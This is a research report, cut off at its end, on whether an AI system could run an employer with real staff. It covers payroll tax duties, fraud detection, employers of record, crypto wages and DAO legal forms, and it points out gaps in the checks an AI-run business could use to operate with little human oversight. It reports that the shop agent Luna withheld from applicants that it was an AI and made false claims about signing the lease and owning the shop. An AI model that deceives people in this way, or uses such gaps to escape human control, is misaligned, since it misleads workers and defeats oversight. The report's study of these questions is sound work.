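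The workers' share of Social Security and Medicare taxes on the warehouse's two-week payroll of $16,000 is $1,224. If the company also withholds $100 of income tax from each of its ten workers, it holds $2,224 of the government's money after every payday. An owner who didn't make these payments for a year could personally owe about $58,000, plus interest. In serious cases, willful failure to pay is also a felony punishable by up to five years in prison.

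A responsible person under this rule need not be the responsible party on the EIN application, despite the similar name. The IRS looks for people who had the authority to decide which bills the company paid, for example because they could sign checks or hire and fire staff. More than one person can be liable. A passive owner with full access to the bank account would usually count as responsible. A nominee with no power over the money might have a good defense.

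The owner would be liable only if they also acted willfully. Paying suppliers while knowing payroll tax is overdue generally counts as willful, and courts have often treated reckless disregard of an obvious risk the same way. A passive owner who honestly believed the taxes were up to date might escape liability, but one who ignored letters from the IRS probably would not.

This gives a named person a good reason to check that the taxes have been paid, but much less reason to ask who chose the staff or what the business is for. The check takes a few minutes with a statement from the payroll company. The owner of an AI-run employer would have a strong incentive to step in if the business ran short of cash and paid its suppliers before its taxes, but could stay passive at little personal risk while it paid its taxes on time.

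### Employer registration in Britain

A British company must register as an employer with HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, normally before its first payday, and give details of its directors. If the company was formed since November 2025, those directors' identities were already checked at formation. The registration form therefore does little more to help find a human behind the company, but HMRC starts with a more reliable name than an American agency does.

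The main difference is how often the company reports. A British employer must normally report each worker's pay and deductions to HMRC on or before every payday. A company that paid its workers every two weeks would send 26 reports a year whether it had ten workers or 100, though the reports for 100 would have more entries. HMRC can notice within weeks that an employer has stopped reporting. In the United States, the federal return covering a January payday is not due until the end of April.

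British law may also give an inattentive director more reason to worry. HMRC can make company officers personally pay unpaid National Insurance, the British social security contribution, if the failure was due to their fraud or neglect. Neglect describes a passive director's conduct better than willfulness does. But the rule applies only when contributions go unpaid.

### How agencies find employers that don't exist

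The best evidence on false employer registrations comes from fraud against unemployment insurance. Someone registers a business that does no work, reports wages for invented staff or people whose identities they have stolen, and claims benefits as if those workers had lost their jobs. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General was already investigating such schemes by 2009. *Three Houston Residents Sentenced, One Pending For Unemployment Insurance Fraud*, in San Marcos Corridor News, describes a Texas case in which investigators found people using stolen identities to file claims against fictitious companies.

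An older audit in Iowa shows how hard it can be to find out who is behind fictitious employer accounts. Auditors confirmed 20 such accounts, which had cost the state a little over $97,000, according to Radio Iowa's *State auditor finds thousands of dollars of improper unemployment benefits* (2016). The state agency had spotted some of the illegal activity but missed its full extent, according to Business Record's *State audit* (2016). When the audit came out, nobody had been charged and it was unclear who had set up the accounts, Associated Press' *Audit* (2016) reported.

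NASWA's *Fight Employer Fraud with the Integrity Data Hub (IDH)* (2026), from the association of state workforce agencies, says that fraud involving employer accounts has been rising since the pandemic. States have shared reports of fictitious employers through the association's data hub since July 2023, and a newer service compares each new registration with those records in real time. Part of the check now happens at registration, but a match depends on some state having caught the same operation before. In May, NASWA's *Slamming the Door on Fictitious Employers* (2026) offered states training in strengthening the registration process.

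These sources do not give the share of false employers that states catch. Winnipeg Free Press' *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026) reports a GAO estimate that fraud took 11% to 15% of unemployment payments from April 2020 through May 2023. That estimate covers every kind of fraud during an emergency, including false claims against real employers.

Federal payroll returns show a similar pattern. Accounting Today's *Fraudsters file false quarterly returns to steal tax refunds* reports that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration alerted the IRS in October 2024 to more than $93 million in fraudulent refunds issued to 20 businesses. Most of the payments were stopped, but the criminals received at least $2.7 million.

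The IRS also keeps a list of suspicious EINs. Examiners add an EIN when they contact a business to verify the tax withheld on workers' wage statements and learn that the business is bogus. CPA Practice Advisor (2015) reported that the IRS still processed 233 business tax returns in 2014 with EINs already on the list, and that 97 of them claimed refunds totaling over $2.5 million. According to TIGTA, the IRS has since checked its other business records for more EINs connected to the responsible parties on the list. This check could expose a group of companies with the same responsible party once examiners had found one of them.

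An AI-run warehouse with ten real workers would show far fewer of the signs that these systems detect. Fictitious employers attract attention because they take money out of public programs and because their supposed staff did no work. The warehouse would pay into those programs, and its wage reports would match its workers' tax returns. If a worker lost their job and claimed benefits, the state would write to the company to check the claim, and an AI system could answer correctly from the payroll records.

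## What did pandemic loan fraud show about fictitious employers?

In 2020 and 2021 the US government backed about $800 billion in loans to businesses, and the size of each loan depended mainly on what the business said it paid its workers. Some borrowers invented workers or whole companies. Their loans are the best large-scale evidence on whether an employer that exists only on paper can get past US checks on businesses.

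### How an invented worker became money

Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) in March 2020 so small businesses could keep paying their staff during the pandemic. Banks and other private lenders made the loans, and the Small Business Administration (SBA) guaranteed them in full. A business that kept its staff and spent at least 60% of the money on payroll normally did not have to repay the loan.

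According to GAO's *COVID Relief Fraud Schemes and Indicators in SBA Pandemic Programs* (2023), lenders mainly had to confirm that they had received the borrower's certifications and payroll documents. Under bank identity rules, they still had to verify who the borrower was, but not whether its workers existed. One online lender stated that it had processed more than 75% of its approved applications without human review.

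The most a business could normally borrow was 2.5 times its average monthly payroll, and no worker could count for more than $100,000 a year. The ten-person warehouse, paying $20 an hour, has a yearly payroll of $416,000, so it could have borrowed about $86,667. An owner with no staff at all who claimed ten workers at $100,000 each could have borrowed more than twice as much:

10 × $100,000 ÷ 12 × 2.5 = $208,333

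Each invented worker could therefore add up to $20,833 to a loan. GAO found a trucking company that had claimed 499 employees and received $10 million, all of which the SBA forgave. Wage records showed that the company had paid no more than 32 people in any quarter around that time. Even if all 32 had earned $100,000 a year, their wages would have supported a loan of only about $667,000. GAO presents the discrepancy as a warning sign, not as proven fraud.

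### How much of the lending was fraudulent?

In 2023, the SBA's inspector general published the best-known official estimate, which put potentially fraudulent lending at more than $200 billion. It covers the PPP and a separate disaster loan program, which together paid out about $1.2 trillion. Only about $64 billion of the estimate concerned the PPP. The inspector general's staff searched the loan data for warning signs they knew from their investigations, such as many applications from one internet address. The office repeated the figure in March 2025 (Coleman, 2025, *SBA OIG Urges SBA to Investigate $200 Billion of COVID-19 Fraud*).

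The SBA thought this estimate was far too high and put likely fraud in the two programs at about $36 billion. Much of the gap probably comes from how far each office investigated after the first warning sign. According to GAO, the SBA's automated screening flagged about 2.9 million PPP loans and applications. Staff and contractors then examined the roughly 315,000 that looked riskiest and referred over 134,000 loans to the inspector general as likely fraud. Counting every flagged loan would include honest borrowers with odd paperwork, but confirmed suspicions leave out any fraud in loans that nobody examined.

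Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, made an estimate from public data. They looked for four main warning signs:

| Warning sign | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|
| Unregistered business | Corporations and LLCs that borrowed, with state company registers |
| Shared home address | Loans to several businesses at one residential address |
| Implausible pay | Pay per worker implied by the loan, with the norm for that industry and area |
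| Conflicting job numbers | Workers claimed for the PPP loan, with workers claimed for a disaster program grant |

The last comparison worked because borrowers had an incentive to lie differently to the two programs. The disaster grant paid $1,000 per worker, up to $10,000, and many borrowers claimed ten workers on that application while telling the PPP that they worked alone.

In *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*, Griffin (2022) told a congressional subcommittee that 1.41 million loans, worth $64.2 billion, had at least one of these signs. A looser count reached $117.3 billion. It used a lower threshold for suspicious pay and added loans in places where borrowers in an industry outnumbered the businesses the Census Bureau had counted there. One cluster was 938 loans of $20,000 each for crop farming in downtown Chicago.

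### Online lenders and their defenders

Online lenders, often called fintechs, made 32.5% of all PPP loans but 60.9% of the suspicious ones, according to the study's figures in the American Bankers Association's *PPP Background*. The 12 lenders with the highest rates of suspicious loans were all fintechs. But Square and Intuit, which also lend online, had some of the lowest rates. Both had many business customers before the pandemic, so knowing the borrower beforehand may have mattered more than meeting in person.

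Congress's push to get the money out quickly doesn't explain the timing of suspicious loans very well. SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) describes screening that the agency added before PPP loans were approved in 2021, yet Griffin and colleagues found that suspicious lending by fintechs was four times as high that year as at the start of the program.

Dominitz (2022), in *Using Metrics of Potential Misreporting to Assess the Extent of PPP Fraud*, objects that the warning signs disproportionately flag honest people who work alone from home. Blueacorn, a firm that processed applications for two of the lenders with high rates, funded the paper. Of the businesses Blueacorn served, 99.8% reported a single job and over 90% had a residential address, compared with about 35% and 42% of traditional lenders' borrowers. Dominitz adds that nobody knows how many of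 the flagged loans were fraudulent.

Griffin answers the first objection fairly well in his testimony. Fintech loans had more warning signs within every type of borrower, and still did after the researchers controlled for many loan features. Fintech borrowers were also more than 3.4 times as likely to have a felony record, which has nothing to do with working from home. The second objection stands, because Griffin concedes that the measures flag some honest borrowers. He argues that they also miss many dishonest ones, but neither number is known.

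In June 2025, a jury convicted Blueacorn's co-founder Stephanie Hockridge of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. According to a Justice Department statement carried by Compliance Alliance, she recruited agents to coach borrowers on false applications, and the fraudulent loans totaled over $63 million. The verdict shows that at least one intermediary had helped with false applications it was supposed to screen out, though it doesn't settle the statistical argument.

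The Cato Institute's *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure?* puts more of the blame on the government, because its full guarantee gave lenders no reason to check applicants closely. Kruger, who co-wrote the study, has made a similar complaint about middlemen who lose nothing when a loan is fraudulent.

Many of the loans in this dispute claimed no employees other than the borrower, because a borrower who reports one job is usually claiming to be self-employed. These loans are much better evidence of how easily a person could invent a business than of how easily they could invent a workforce.

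### Comparing the claimed workers with wage records

GAO's audit is more relevant to fictitious employers because it covered only borrowers who claimed two or more workers. GAO compared these claims with the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database of employers' new-hire reports and the quarterly wage reports they send to states.

GAO found that almost 772,500 PPP recipients had no wage records between October 2019 and September 2020. In another comparison, over 291,100 had records showing clearly fewer workers than they had claimed. GAO allowed for normal changes in staffing by ignoring differences of up to 10%, or up to 50% for businesses with fewer than ten workers. It also used the highest number of workers on record before the application, although the program generally asked for an average.

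The SBA replied that some real businesses might have filed their wage reports late or not at all, and that early confusion about how to count part-time staff had caused honest mistakes. GAO accepted both possibilities. It had already excluded nonprofits, religious organizations and farms that it could not match, because many states do not require them to report wages. The 772,500 can't all be fictitious, but it is hard to believe that most were real employers that had paid several people and reported none of it for a year.

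Employers' wage reports for late 2019 were due before the first loans went out in April 2020. The SBA could not have checked the loans against the database, because federal law limits access to listed agencies and the SBA was not one of them, but it could have asked the IRS for similar information from employers' tax returns. For the disaster loans, it later began checking borrowers against tax transcripts, which are much harder to fake than documents the borrower uploads.

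### Two borrowers with phantom employees

One borrower in GAO's audit received four PPP loans totaling about $2.9 million after claiming an average wage bill of over $1.5 million a month. Only one of the borrower's businesses appeared in the wage records, and its highest monthly wage bill was $26,077. GAO calculated that this would have supported less than $92,000 in loans. The borrower pleaded guilty to several counts, including bank fraud.

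Another borrower claimed more than 100 employees at two businesses and supported the claim with forged documents showing payrolls of over $100,000 a month at each. Neither business had any wage records. The borrower obtained over $1.1 million from the two programs and pleaded guilty to bank fraud and money laundering.

In both cases, comparing the claims with wage records reveals the lie almost immediately. But GAO made these comparisons afterwards and does not say how investigators first found the borrowers. A bank report or a tip may have led to them.

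Real businesses also padded their payrolls. LexBlog's *PPP Loan Fraud* (2026) describes the owner of two family trucking businesses in Fresno, California, who falsified employee records and inflated wages to get over $1 million, then bought farmland. He repaid the money before sentencing and still got 14 months in prison.

Lenders stopped some attempts. One group of conspirators submitted 22 loan applications for 12 businesses, ten of which shared an address. Lenders refused 17 of the applications, but the other five still brought in more than $995,000.

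### Recovering the money

Most enforcement came years after the loans. By January 2026, the Justice Department's Fraud Section had prosecuted over 200 people for PPP fraud and seized more than $78 million in cash, according to SBA OIG (2026). The seized cash equals a little over 0.1% of the $64 billion in suspicious loans, though other prosecutors also recover money and some borrowers have repaid.

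Enforcement picked up in 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eastern District of Texas joins DOJ Fraud Division, SBA, and SBA OIG* (2026) reports that a campaign between June and September involved over 160 defendants and about $245 million in intended losses. The SBA has suspended 870,000 borrowers, whom it links to $39 billion in suspected fraud across the two programs, and is sending demands for repayment. MyChesCo's *SBA Moves to Collect $22B in Suspected Fraud Loans* describes the SBA's attempt to recover part of the money. Suspending a borrower takes much less proof than convicting one, so the suspension figures are a better measure of how many loans look suspicious than of how many people committed a crime.

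Congress has given prosecutors ten years to bring charges, so new cases over the 2020 loans could begin as late as 2030. An AI-run employer that needed its workers for only a year or two could have finished with them by then. The delay is avoidable, though, because an agency that had the wage records from the start could have checked loan applications against them before paying.

### Would the same checks find an employer with real workers?

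The ten-person warehouse would probably show none of the four warning signs in the University of Texas study. It is a registered company in a commercial building, pays ordinary wages, and has no reason to report different numbers of workers to different agencies. The wage records in GAO's comparison would confirm that all ten people exist, but would not show that an AI system had hired them.

The loans are also poor evidence that such a business could survive. A fraudulent PPP borrower had to keep up a false story only for an application and, some months later, a request for forgiveness. Its invented employees could not complain about late pay, get injured or call the labor department. An employer with real staff has to find money for wages every two weeks and deal with whatever its workers do, possibly for years, and none of these fraudsters had to show that they could do this.

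The pressure to pay quickly was also unusual, and ordinary employers don't get forgivable loans for each person they add to the payroll. The PPP is therefore a better guide to what happens in an emergency than to how cautious banks normally are. But company registries and the online EIN system check little even in calm times.

In every case described here, people chose the scheme, and they usually had a use for the money. Only 19% of the 330 fraud cases that GAO reviewed from the two programs involved allegations of stolen personal information, so most of the defendants apparently did not use it. This may partly reflect who gets caught, because a borrower who uses their own name is much easier to find. An AI system would have needed a false identity or a willing human borrower, who could have gone to prison for applying.

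## Can a business hire through someone else's payroll?

A business can have people working for it without registering as an employer. It can pay another firm to employ them, book self-employed workers through a freelance platform, or contract with workers directly. All three cut the paperwork that an AI-run employer would face, but it usually still can't pay anyone unless some account has a human's name on it.

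An employer of record is a firm that legally employs people who work for its client. The client picks the worker, agrees on the wage and assigns the tasks, while the employer of record signs the employment contract and runs payroll. Companies mostly use these firms to hire in places where they have no registered business. A freelance platform is a website that matches clients with self-employed workers and passes on the clients' payments. In direct contracting, the client pays the worker's invoices.

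### Following one paycheck

Take one of the ten warehouse workers, who earns $1,600 every two weeks. Suppose that an employer of record charges $250 per pay period, and that a platform charges the client 5% and the worker 10%. Leaving out insurance and unemployment tax, the money would move like this:

| | Employer of record | Freelance platform | Direct contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | $1,972.40 | $1,680 | $1,600 |
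| Worker receives | $1,377.60, after tax | $1,440, before tax | $1,600, before tax |
| Legal employer | The employer of record | Normally nobody | Normally nobody |
| Who checks the client | The employer of record | The platform and the card issuer or bank | The client's bank |
| Who checks the worker | The employer of record: identity and right to work | The platform: identity and tax details | The client: taxpayer number |
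| Main US tax report on the worker's pay | Wage statement from the employer of record | Form 1099-K from the platform, for high earners | Form 1099-NEC from the client |

The employer of record sends $344.80 of the client's payment to the government. This covers the employer's and worker's shares of Social Security and Medicare taxes, plus $100 of withheld income tax. The platform and the direct client withhold nothing, so the worker has to save for the tax bill.

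A warehouse worker who follows instructions on fixed shifts would usually count as an employee under US law, even if the contract calls them a contractor. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring business proves, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. Platforms and direct contracts therefore suit errands and one-off jobs. For a permanent warehouse crew, an AI-run employer would need an employer of record or its own payroll. Without either, it would risk a labor department asking who was in charge.

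### What the client has to prove

An employer of record has its own reasons to check clients, even though US anti-money-laundering rules generally do not treat it as a bank. It owes the workers their wages even if the client stops paying, and it must follow US sanctions law like any other business. It commonly asks a new client for company registration papers, the owners' names, identification for whoever signs, and often a deposit. A company with no humans would have trouble providing this information, but one with a passive owner could provide all of it truthfully.

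Freelance platforms tend to ask less of clients at the start. A platform that collects the money before work begins loses little if a client disappears, so it can often let a new client post a job with an email address and a payment card. The strongest identity check on the client may then be the one the card issuer made years earlier. Upwork, one of the largest platforms, does reserve the right in its user agreement to demand official documents confirming a user's identity and authority to act for a business. Platforms have more reason to check workers, partly because some workers use false identities.

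A client that contracts directly with a worker, without an intermediary, needs a bank account to pay from. It must also collect the worker's taxpayer number and withhold 24% of the pay if the worker refuses to give it.

### What tax authorities learn about the client

An employer of record files wage statements, new-hire reports and payroll tax returns under its own name and tax number. The ten-person warehouse, which would normally make 37 filings in a year, would make only one, the application for its own EIN. The payroll system would show ten more employees of a staffing business and nothing about the warehouse. The client would be missing from those records even if it had 1,000 workers.

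A US business that pays a contractor directly must report payments totaling $2,000 or more in a year on Form 1099-NEC, which names both the worker and the client. The threshold was $600 for payments made before 2026. If the business pays through a platform that counts as a payment network, it does not have to file this form. The platform reports the payments on Form 1099-K instead, but federal law requires this only for workers who receive more than $20,000 in over 200 transactions. Someone who earned $15,000 from 30 jobs might not appear on any federal information return, though some states set lower thresholds.

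EU rules are much stricter about workers. Since 2023, the DAC7 directive has required platforms to collect the name, address, date of birth and tax number of each individual who sells services, and to report that person's earnings to a tax authority every January. The exemption for small sellers of goods does not cover people who sell their labor. If a worker ignores two reminders, the platform must eventually close the account or withhold payment.

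But DAC7 reports do not identify the buyer of the work. The tax authority uses them to check whether a courier declared their income, and that check is the same whether the customer was a bakery or an AI system.

### When an AI agent books the worker

In February 2026, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people for physical tasks, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). An agent can search for workers, post a task and check that the work is complete before releasing payment, as HRD's *AI’s latest side hustle* explains. The site had 500,000 users within two weeks, according to Liteplo's profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, but the Ars Technica reporter spent two days looking for work there and earned nothing.

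Calling the agent the customer does not specify whose account it uses. An agent that pays by card relies on a cardholder whose identity a bank has already checked, just as Meow's banking service relies on a verified owner. Payment in cryptocurrency may not need a cardholder.

### Luna's shop in San Francisco

The best-documented case of an AI system hiring regular staff is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district that opened in April 2026. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to spend, a company credit card and internet access, and asked it to set up a profitable shop. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, prices, opening hours and decor.

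*This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) reports that Andon Labs' team first did the physical work in the shop. Luna then decided it needed staff, advertised on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, and interviewed 20 people. It made some offers within about three minutes and turned down computer science students because they had never worked in retail. The founders told Leib they only watched. Most reports say Luna hired two full-time workers, but an employee quoted in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* works part-time and was one of three.

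Luna did not always tell applicants that they were talking to an AI system, but it admitted this when asked directly. When one applicant asked why the camera was off, Luna replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face", according to NBC News reporting relayed in PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Felix Johnson, who got a job, asked whether he would speak to a human during the interviews and learned that he would not, according to SFist. Luna explained that mentioning AI in the job listing would "likely deter good applicants", as quoted in The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Andon Labs treated this as behavior that future systems would need guardrails against.

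The formal steps required people, and founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund signed the three-year lease. At the rent they gave Leib, about $7,500 a month, the lease commits the tenant to around $270,000, well over twice Luna's budget. A landlord would want a tenant that could pay this and be held to the lease in court, and Luna is not a legal person. Petersson also said that Luna sometimes struggled with permits and other legal matters. Commercial services were easier, and Luna arranged trash collection, a security system and internet access by itself.

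Andon Labs employs the workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. It says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone.

Luna's statements about its position are unreliable. It told NBC News it had signed the lease. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, it first said it owned the shop, and later that Andon Labs Inc. owned all of it. When asked who a workers' union would bargain with, Luna answered "with me", although the workers' legal employer is Andon Labs. A job applicant who relied on these answers would have been wrong about who owed them wages.

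In August, one of the workers lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) attributes the decision to Luna, but The Next Web's account describes more human involvement. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and forgotten it. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

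The shop has not made a profit. By September it had about $60,000 left, according to SFGate's account of a visit, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist.

Luna's hiring is good evidence that an AI system can recruit people for ordinary jobs, and Luna apparently handled any obstacles the applicants raised. The case provides little evidence about registration, because Andon Labs supplied the legal employer before Luna began. An existing company that has normal banking and knows an AI is choosing its staff is also much more accommodating than a commercial employer of record would be.

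Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has a similar structure. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the company signed the lease there too. An agent called Mona runs the business. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Petersson said the café passed a Swedish labor inspection. Mona also got a permit for outdoor seating through a police website. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' explanation that this site did not require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use to log in to banks and public services. The missing login check seems to have mattered more than the quality of the paperwork. The police sent back Mona's first application, which included a sketch of a street it had never seen, but approved a later one.

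### Does an intermediary remove the barrier?

An AI system with money could hire workers through an employer of record, which would be their legal employer and handle nearly all the payroll registration the client would otherwise have to file. The client would still face identity checks. The employer of record has to know whom to invoice and whom to sue, so it asks many of the questions a bank would ask, and the client usually needs a bank account to pay it.

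Like a bank, an employer of record can confirm that a client's owner exists, but it has no routine way to learn who chose the workers. When a client wants to dismiss someone, the employer of record needs a lawful reason and may ask for evidence, such as attendance records, which an AI system could email. Andon Labs noticed how Luna handled its late employee because the purpose of the experiment is to observe Luna.

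Using an intermediary may even make a passive owner less attentive. Worry about unpaid payroll tax gives an owner a reason to look at the accounts, but with an intermediary that worry falls mainly on the intermediary. The IRS may still pursue a client that actually directs the workers.

When a business hires through an intermediary, investigators can no longer find it by searching payroll records. They have to learn which intermediary it uses and then ask for that firm's files. But those files would connect the business to every worker it had hired there, and would show who signed and which account paid. If an AI system kept 1,000 workers with one employer of record, a single subpoena could reveal all of them. If it spread them over ten such firms, it would have to pass ten checks, and someone at any of the firms could ask to speak to the owner.

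An employer of record can also end the contract merely because it doubts the next invoice will be paid, while a tax agency would need proof of wrongdoing to act. Workers can also complain to its human staff, because it is the firm named in their contract. An AI-run employer that hired this way would avoid most of the government's forms, but it would depend on a private company that could take away its whole workforce at a few weeks' notice.

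## Can cryptocurrency and blockchain legal forms replace the bank?

Banks and employers of record can drop a customer they have doubts about. Cryptocurrency lets an AI-run employer hold and send money without the approval of either. Paying someone's living costs with that money is harder, because most landlords and tax agencies want dollars.

### Why software can hold a wallet

A cryptocurrency is digital money recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. A wallet controls an address on the ledger through a private key, which is a very large random number. Any computer can pick such a number and calculate the matching address in a fraction of a second. To make a payment, the wallet signs it with the key, and the computers that maintain the ledger check that the signature fits the address and that the balance is large enough. They cannot check who or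 what holds the key, so an AI system can hold one as easily as a person can.

An AI system that holds the key wouldn't legally own the coins, because it isn't a legal person. They would belong to someone else, and it might be hard to say who. Anyone with enough access to the computer that stores the key could also copy and steal it, and blockchain payments are normally final.

Wages paid in bitcoin could lose a tenth of their value between payday and the day the rent is due. A stablecoin avoids most of this problem. Its issuer promises to redeem each coin for a fixed amount, usually one dollar, and keeps reserves such as US Treasury bills to back the promise.

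A stablecoin's issuer also has some of the control that a bank would have. The software behind the largest dollar stablecoins lets the issuer block an address, and the holder then keeps the private key but can't move the coins. In November 2023, Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $225 million in wallets that it linked to a human trafficking and fraud ring in Southeast Asia. The holders had kept those coins in their own wallets, not with an exchange. An AI-run employer that kept its payroll in stablecoins could lose access to all of it at once. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, but using it would expose the employer and its workers to changes in its price.

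### From the wallet to the rent

After tax, a worker at the ten-person warehouse takes home $1,377.60 every two weeks. Suppose the employer sends that amount in stablecoins and the worker needs it for rent.

| Step | Who asks for identity | Whose identity |
|---|---|---|
| Employer buys stablecoins with dollars | The exchange or the issuer | The company and the people behind it |
| Employer pays the worker's own wallet | Nobody | – |
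| Worker sells the coins for dollars | The exchange | The worker |
| Worker spends the coins with a card instead | The card issuer | The worker |
| Worker rents an apartment | The landlord | The worker, often with proof of income |
| Worker and employer deal with payroll tax | The IRS and state agencies | Both |

The employer can skip the first step if its customers pay in stablecoins, but few customers of a warehouse would pay that way. Otherwise, the exchange will ask it much the same questions as a bank would, because US exchanges also have to follow anti-money-laundering (AML) rules.

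In the later steps, only the landlord has an obvious reason to ask about the employer. But the landlord wants to know whether the income is steady, and a letter confirming the job would usually be enough to show that.

Tax is a bigger obstacle. The IRS treats cryptocurrency paid to an employee as wages, valued in dollars on the day of payment, and collects payroll tax in dollars. For the ten warehouse workers, the withheld tax and the employer's share come to $3,448 every payday, or about $90,000 a year. An employer without a bank account would need another firm to pay this, and that firm would want to verify its client's identity.

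US wage law also complicates paying workers in cryptocurrency. Federal rules require employers to pay the minimum wage in cash or in something like a check that is payable at face value. Read strictly, the rules require at least $580 of each worker's two-week pay to be in dollars, and some states require dollars for all of it. A worker who had agreed to be paid in stablecoins might still have a legal claim against the employer.

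### Rules for issuers and exchanges

The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, makes issuers financial institutions under anti-money-laundering law. They must identify their customers, report suspicious activity, and be technically able to freeze coins when a lawful order requires it. The law takes effect by January 18, 2027. Regulators spent much of 2026 writing the detailed rules, including a June proposal on customer identification.

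A stablecoin issuer's customers are mostly the firms that buy coins from it directly. A warehouse worker whose employer pays in stablecoins may never deal with the issuer, so the issuer's duty to identify its customers probably won't cover the worker or the employer. The issuer can still freeze their coins, because it can freeze coins at any address.

FATF extended its standards to crypto firms in 2019. Its "travel rule" requires a firm that sends cryptocurrency for a customer to pass the sender's and recipient's names to the firm that receives it. When a payment goes from one private wallet to another, there is no firm to collect the names. Adoption is also patchy, with FATF rating only about 40 of 138 jurisdictions as largely compliant with its crypto standards by April 2025.

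EU rules reach somewhat further. Since the end of 2024, European crypto firms have had to collect the sender's and recipient's details for transfers of any size. If the warehouse paid from its own wallet into a worker's account at a European exchange, the exchange would have to obtain the employer's name, probably from the worker, who may know only what the AI system told them. The AML regulation that applies from July 2027 will ban crypto firms from keeping anonymous accounts, but people will still be able to hold their own wallets.

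### What a legal form adds

A cryptocurrency wallet can't sign a lease or be sued for unpaid wages. Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are governed through software on a blockchain, have had the same problem since they began. Their members usually hold tokens that let them vote, and smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain, carry out some decisions automatically. A "legal wrapper" is a company or association formed around a DAO so that it can own property and make contracts. *What Are the Legal Risks of Running a DAO Without a Formal Legal Structure?* (Hoppe, 2026) recommends a wrapper mainly to protect the people involved from personal liability.

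Wyoming created a special type of LLC for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) in 2021. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement*, anyone could form one with a single member, who didn't have to be the founder. The company had to put "DAO" or a similar label in its name, appoint a registered agent and publish an identifier for any smart contract used to run it. If the company chose to be "algorithmically managed", the smart contract was its manager.

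Lawmakers narrowed this a year later. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16* (2022) gives management to the members, alone or together with smart contracts, and requires that people be able to modify those contracts. The act also dissolves a company once it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Statement of Intent to Dissolve*, the form for closing such a company, has a checkbox that covers this. Anyone with an interest in the matter can ask a court to order the dissolution, which it must do if it finds that control has lapsed.

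This is a surprising result for a law meant to accommodate software. The uniform LLC act has no such requirement, and it allows all of an LLC's members to be other companies. An AI-run employer with no human in control would be legally better off as an ordinary LLC than as a Wyoming DAO LLC.

Wyoming's second form is much looser. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) recognizes an association of at least 100 members who have agreed to pursue a common nonprofit purpose, and their agreement can be inferred from their conduct. The association doesn't need an administrator, a member list or an agent to receive lawsuits. It can run its governance "in whole or in part" through a blockchain, and it lasts indefinitely unless its rules provide otherwise. The act contains no rule about human control, and its definition of a person includes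 companies.

The association can trade at a profit and pay reasonable compensation for services, so it could employ warehouse staff. It can't pay dividends, which would matter to an investor but not to an AI system that reinvested all its earnings. The nonprofit purpose and the minimum of 100 members are harder conditions to meet. A court could doubt that 100 companies directed by the same software had joined "by mutual consent". Amendments in the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21* (2026), in force since July, kept the 100-member minimum and made clear that an administrator need not be a member.

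The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state that registers many foreign companies, went furthest in letting software make a company's decisions. The Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* (2022) allows a smart contract to be the manager of a DAO LLC. But the government requires more information about the people involved than any US state does. The company must report each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, address and passport number when it is formed and every year after that, as well as the addresses of any wallets they hold that are associated with the DAO. Anyone with at least 25% of the ownership or votes counts as a beneficial owner. If nobody has that much, the company must name whoever actually controls it.

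| | Wyoming DAO LLC | Wyoming nonprofit association | Marshall Islands DAO LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum members | 1 | 100, who may be companies | 1 |
| Who must be named | A registered agent | Nobody at formation | A registered agent and the beneficial owners |
| What software may decide | It can share management with the members | Governance "in whole or in part" | It can be the manager |
| Must a human be in control? | Yes, or the company dissolves | The act has no such rule | Yes, or the registrar can dissolve the company |

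The two laws that require human control don't define it. A passive owner with the power to replace the software would probably satisfy both. A member with one token out of a million would be a much weaker case, though nobody seems to have tested this in court.

It is also unclear whether a modern AI system counts as a smart contract. Wyoming defines one as code that relies on a blockchain and acts when specified conditions occur. That fits a program that releases a payment after a vote, but not a language model that reads job applications on an ordinary server and decides whom to hire. The smart contract could be written to carry out instructions from the AI system's wallet, but then the public identifier would point to a simple program, not the system making the decisions.

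None of these forms replaces a bank account. A Mondaq article promoting the Marshall Islands form cites as an advantage that its DAO LLCs have managed to open accounts with several financial institutions. A Wyoming DAO needs a tax number to run payroll, and the IRS will still ask for a human responsible party.

### Ooki DAO and the members' debts

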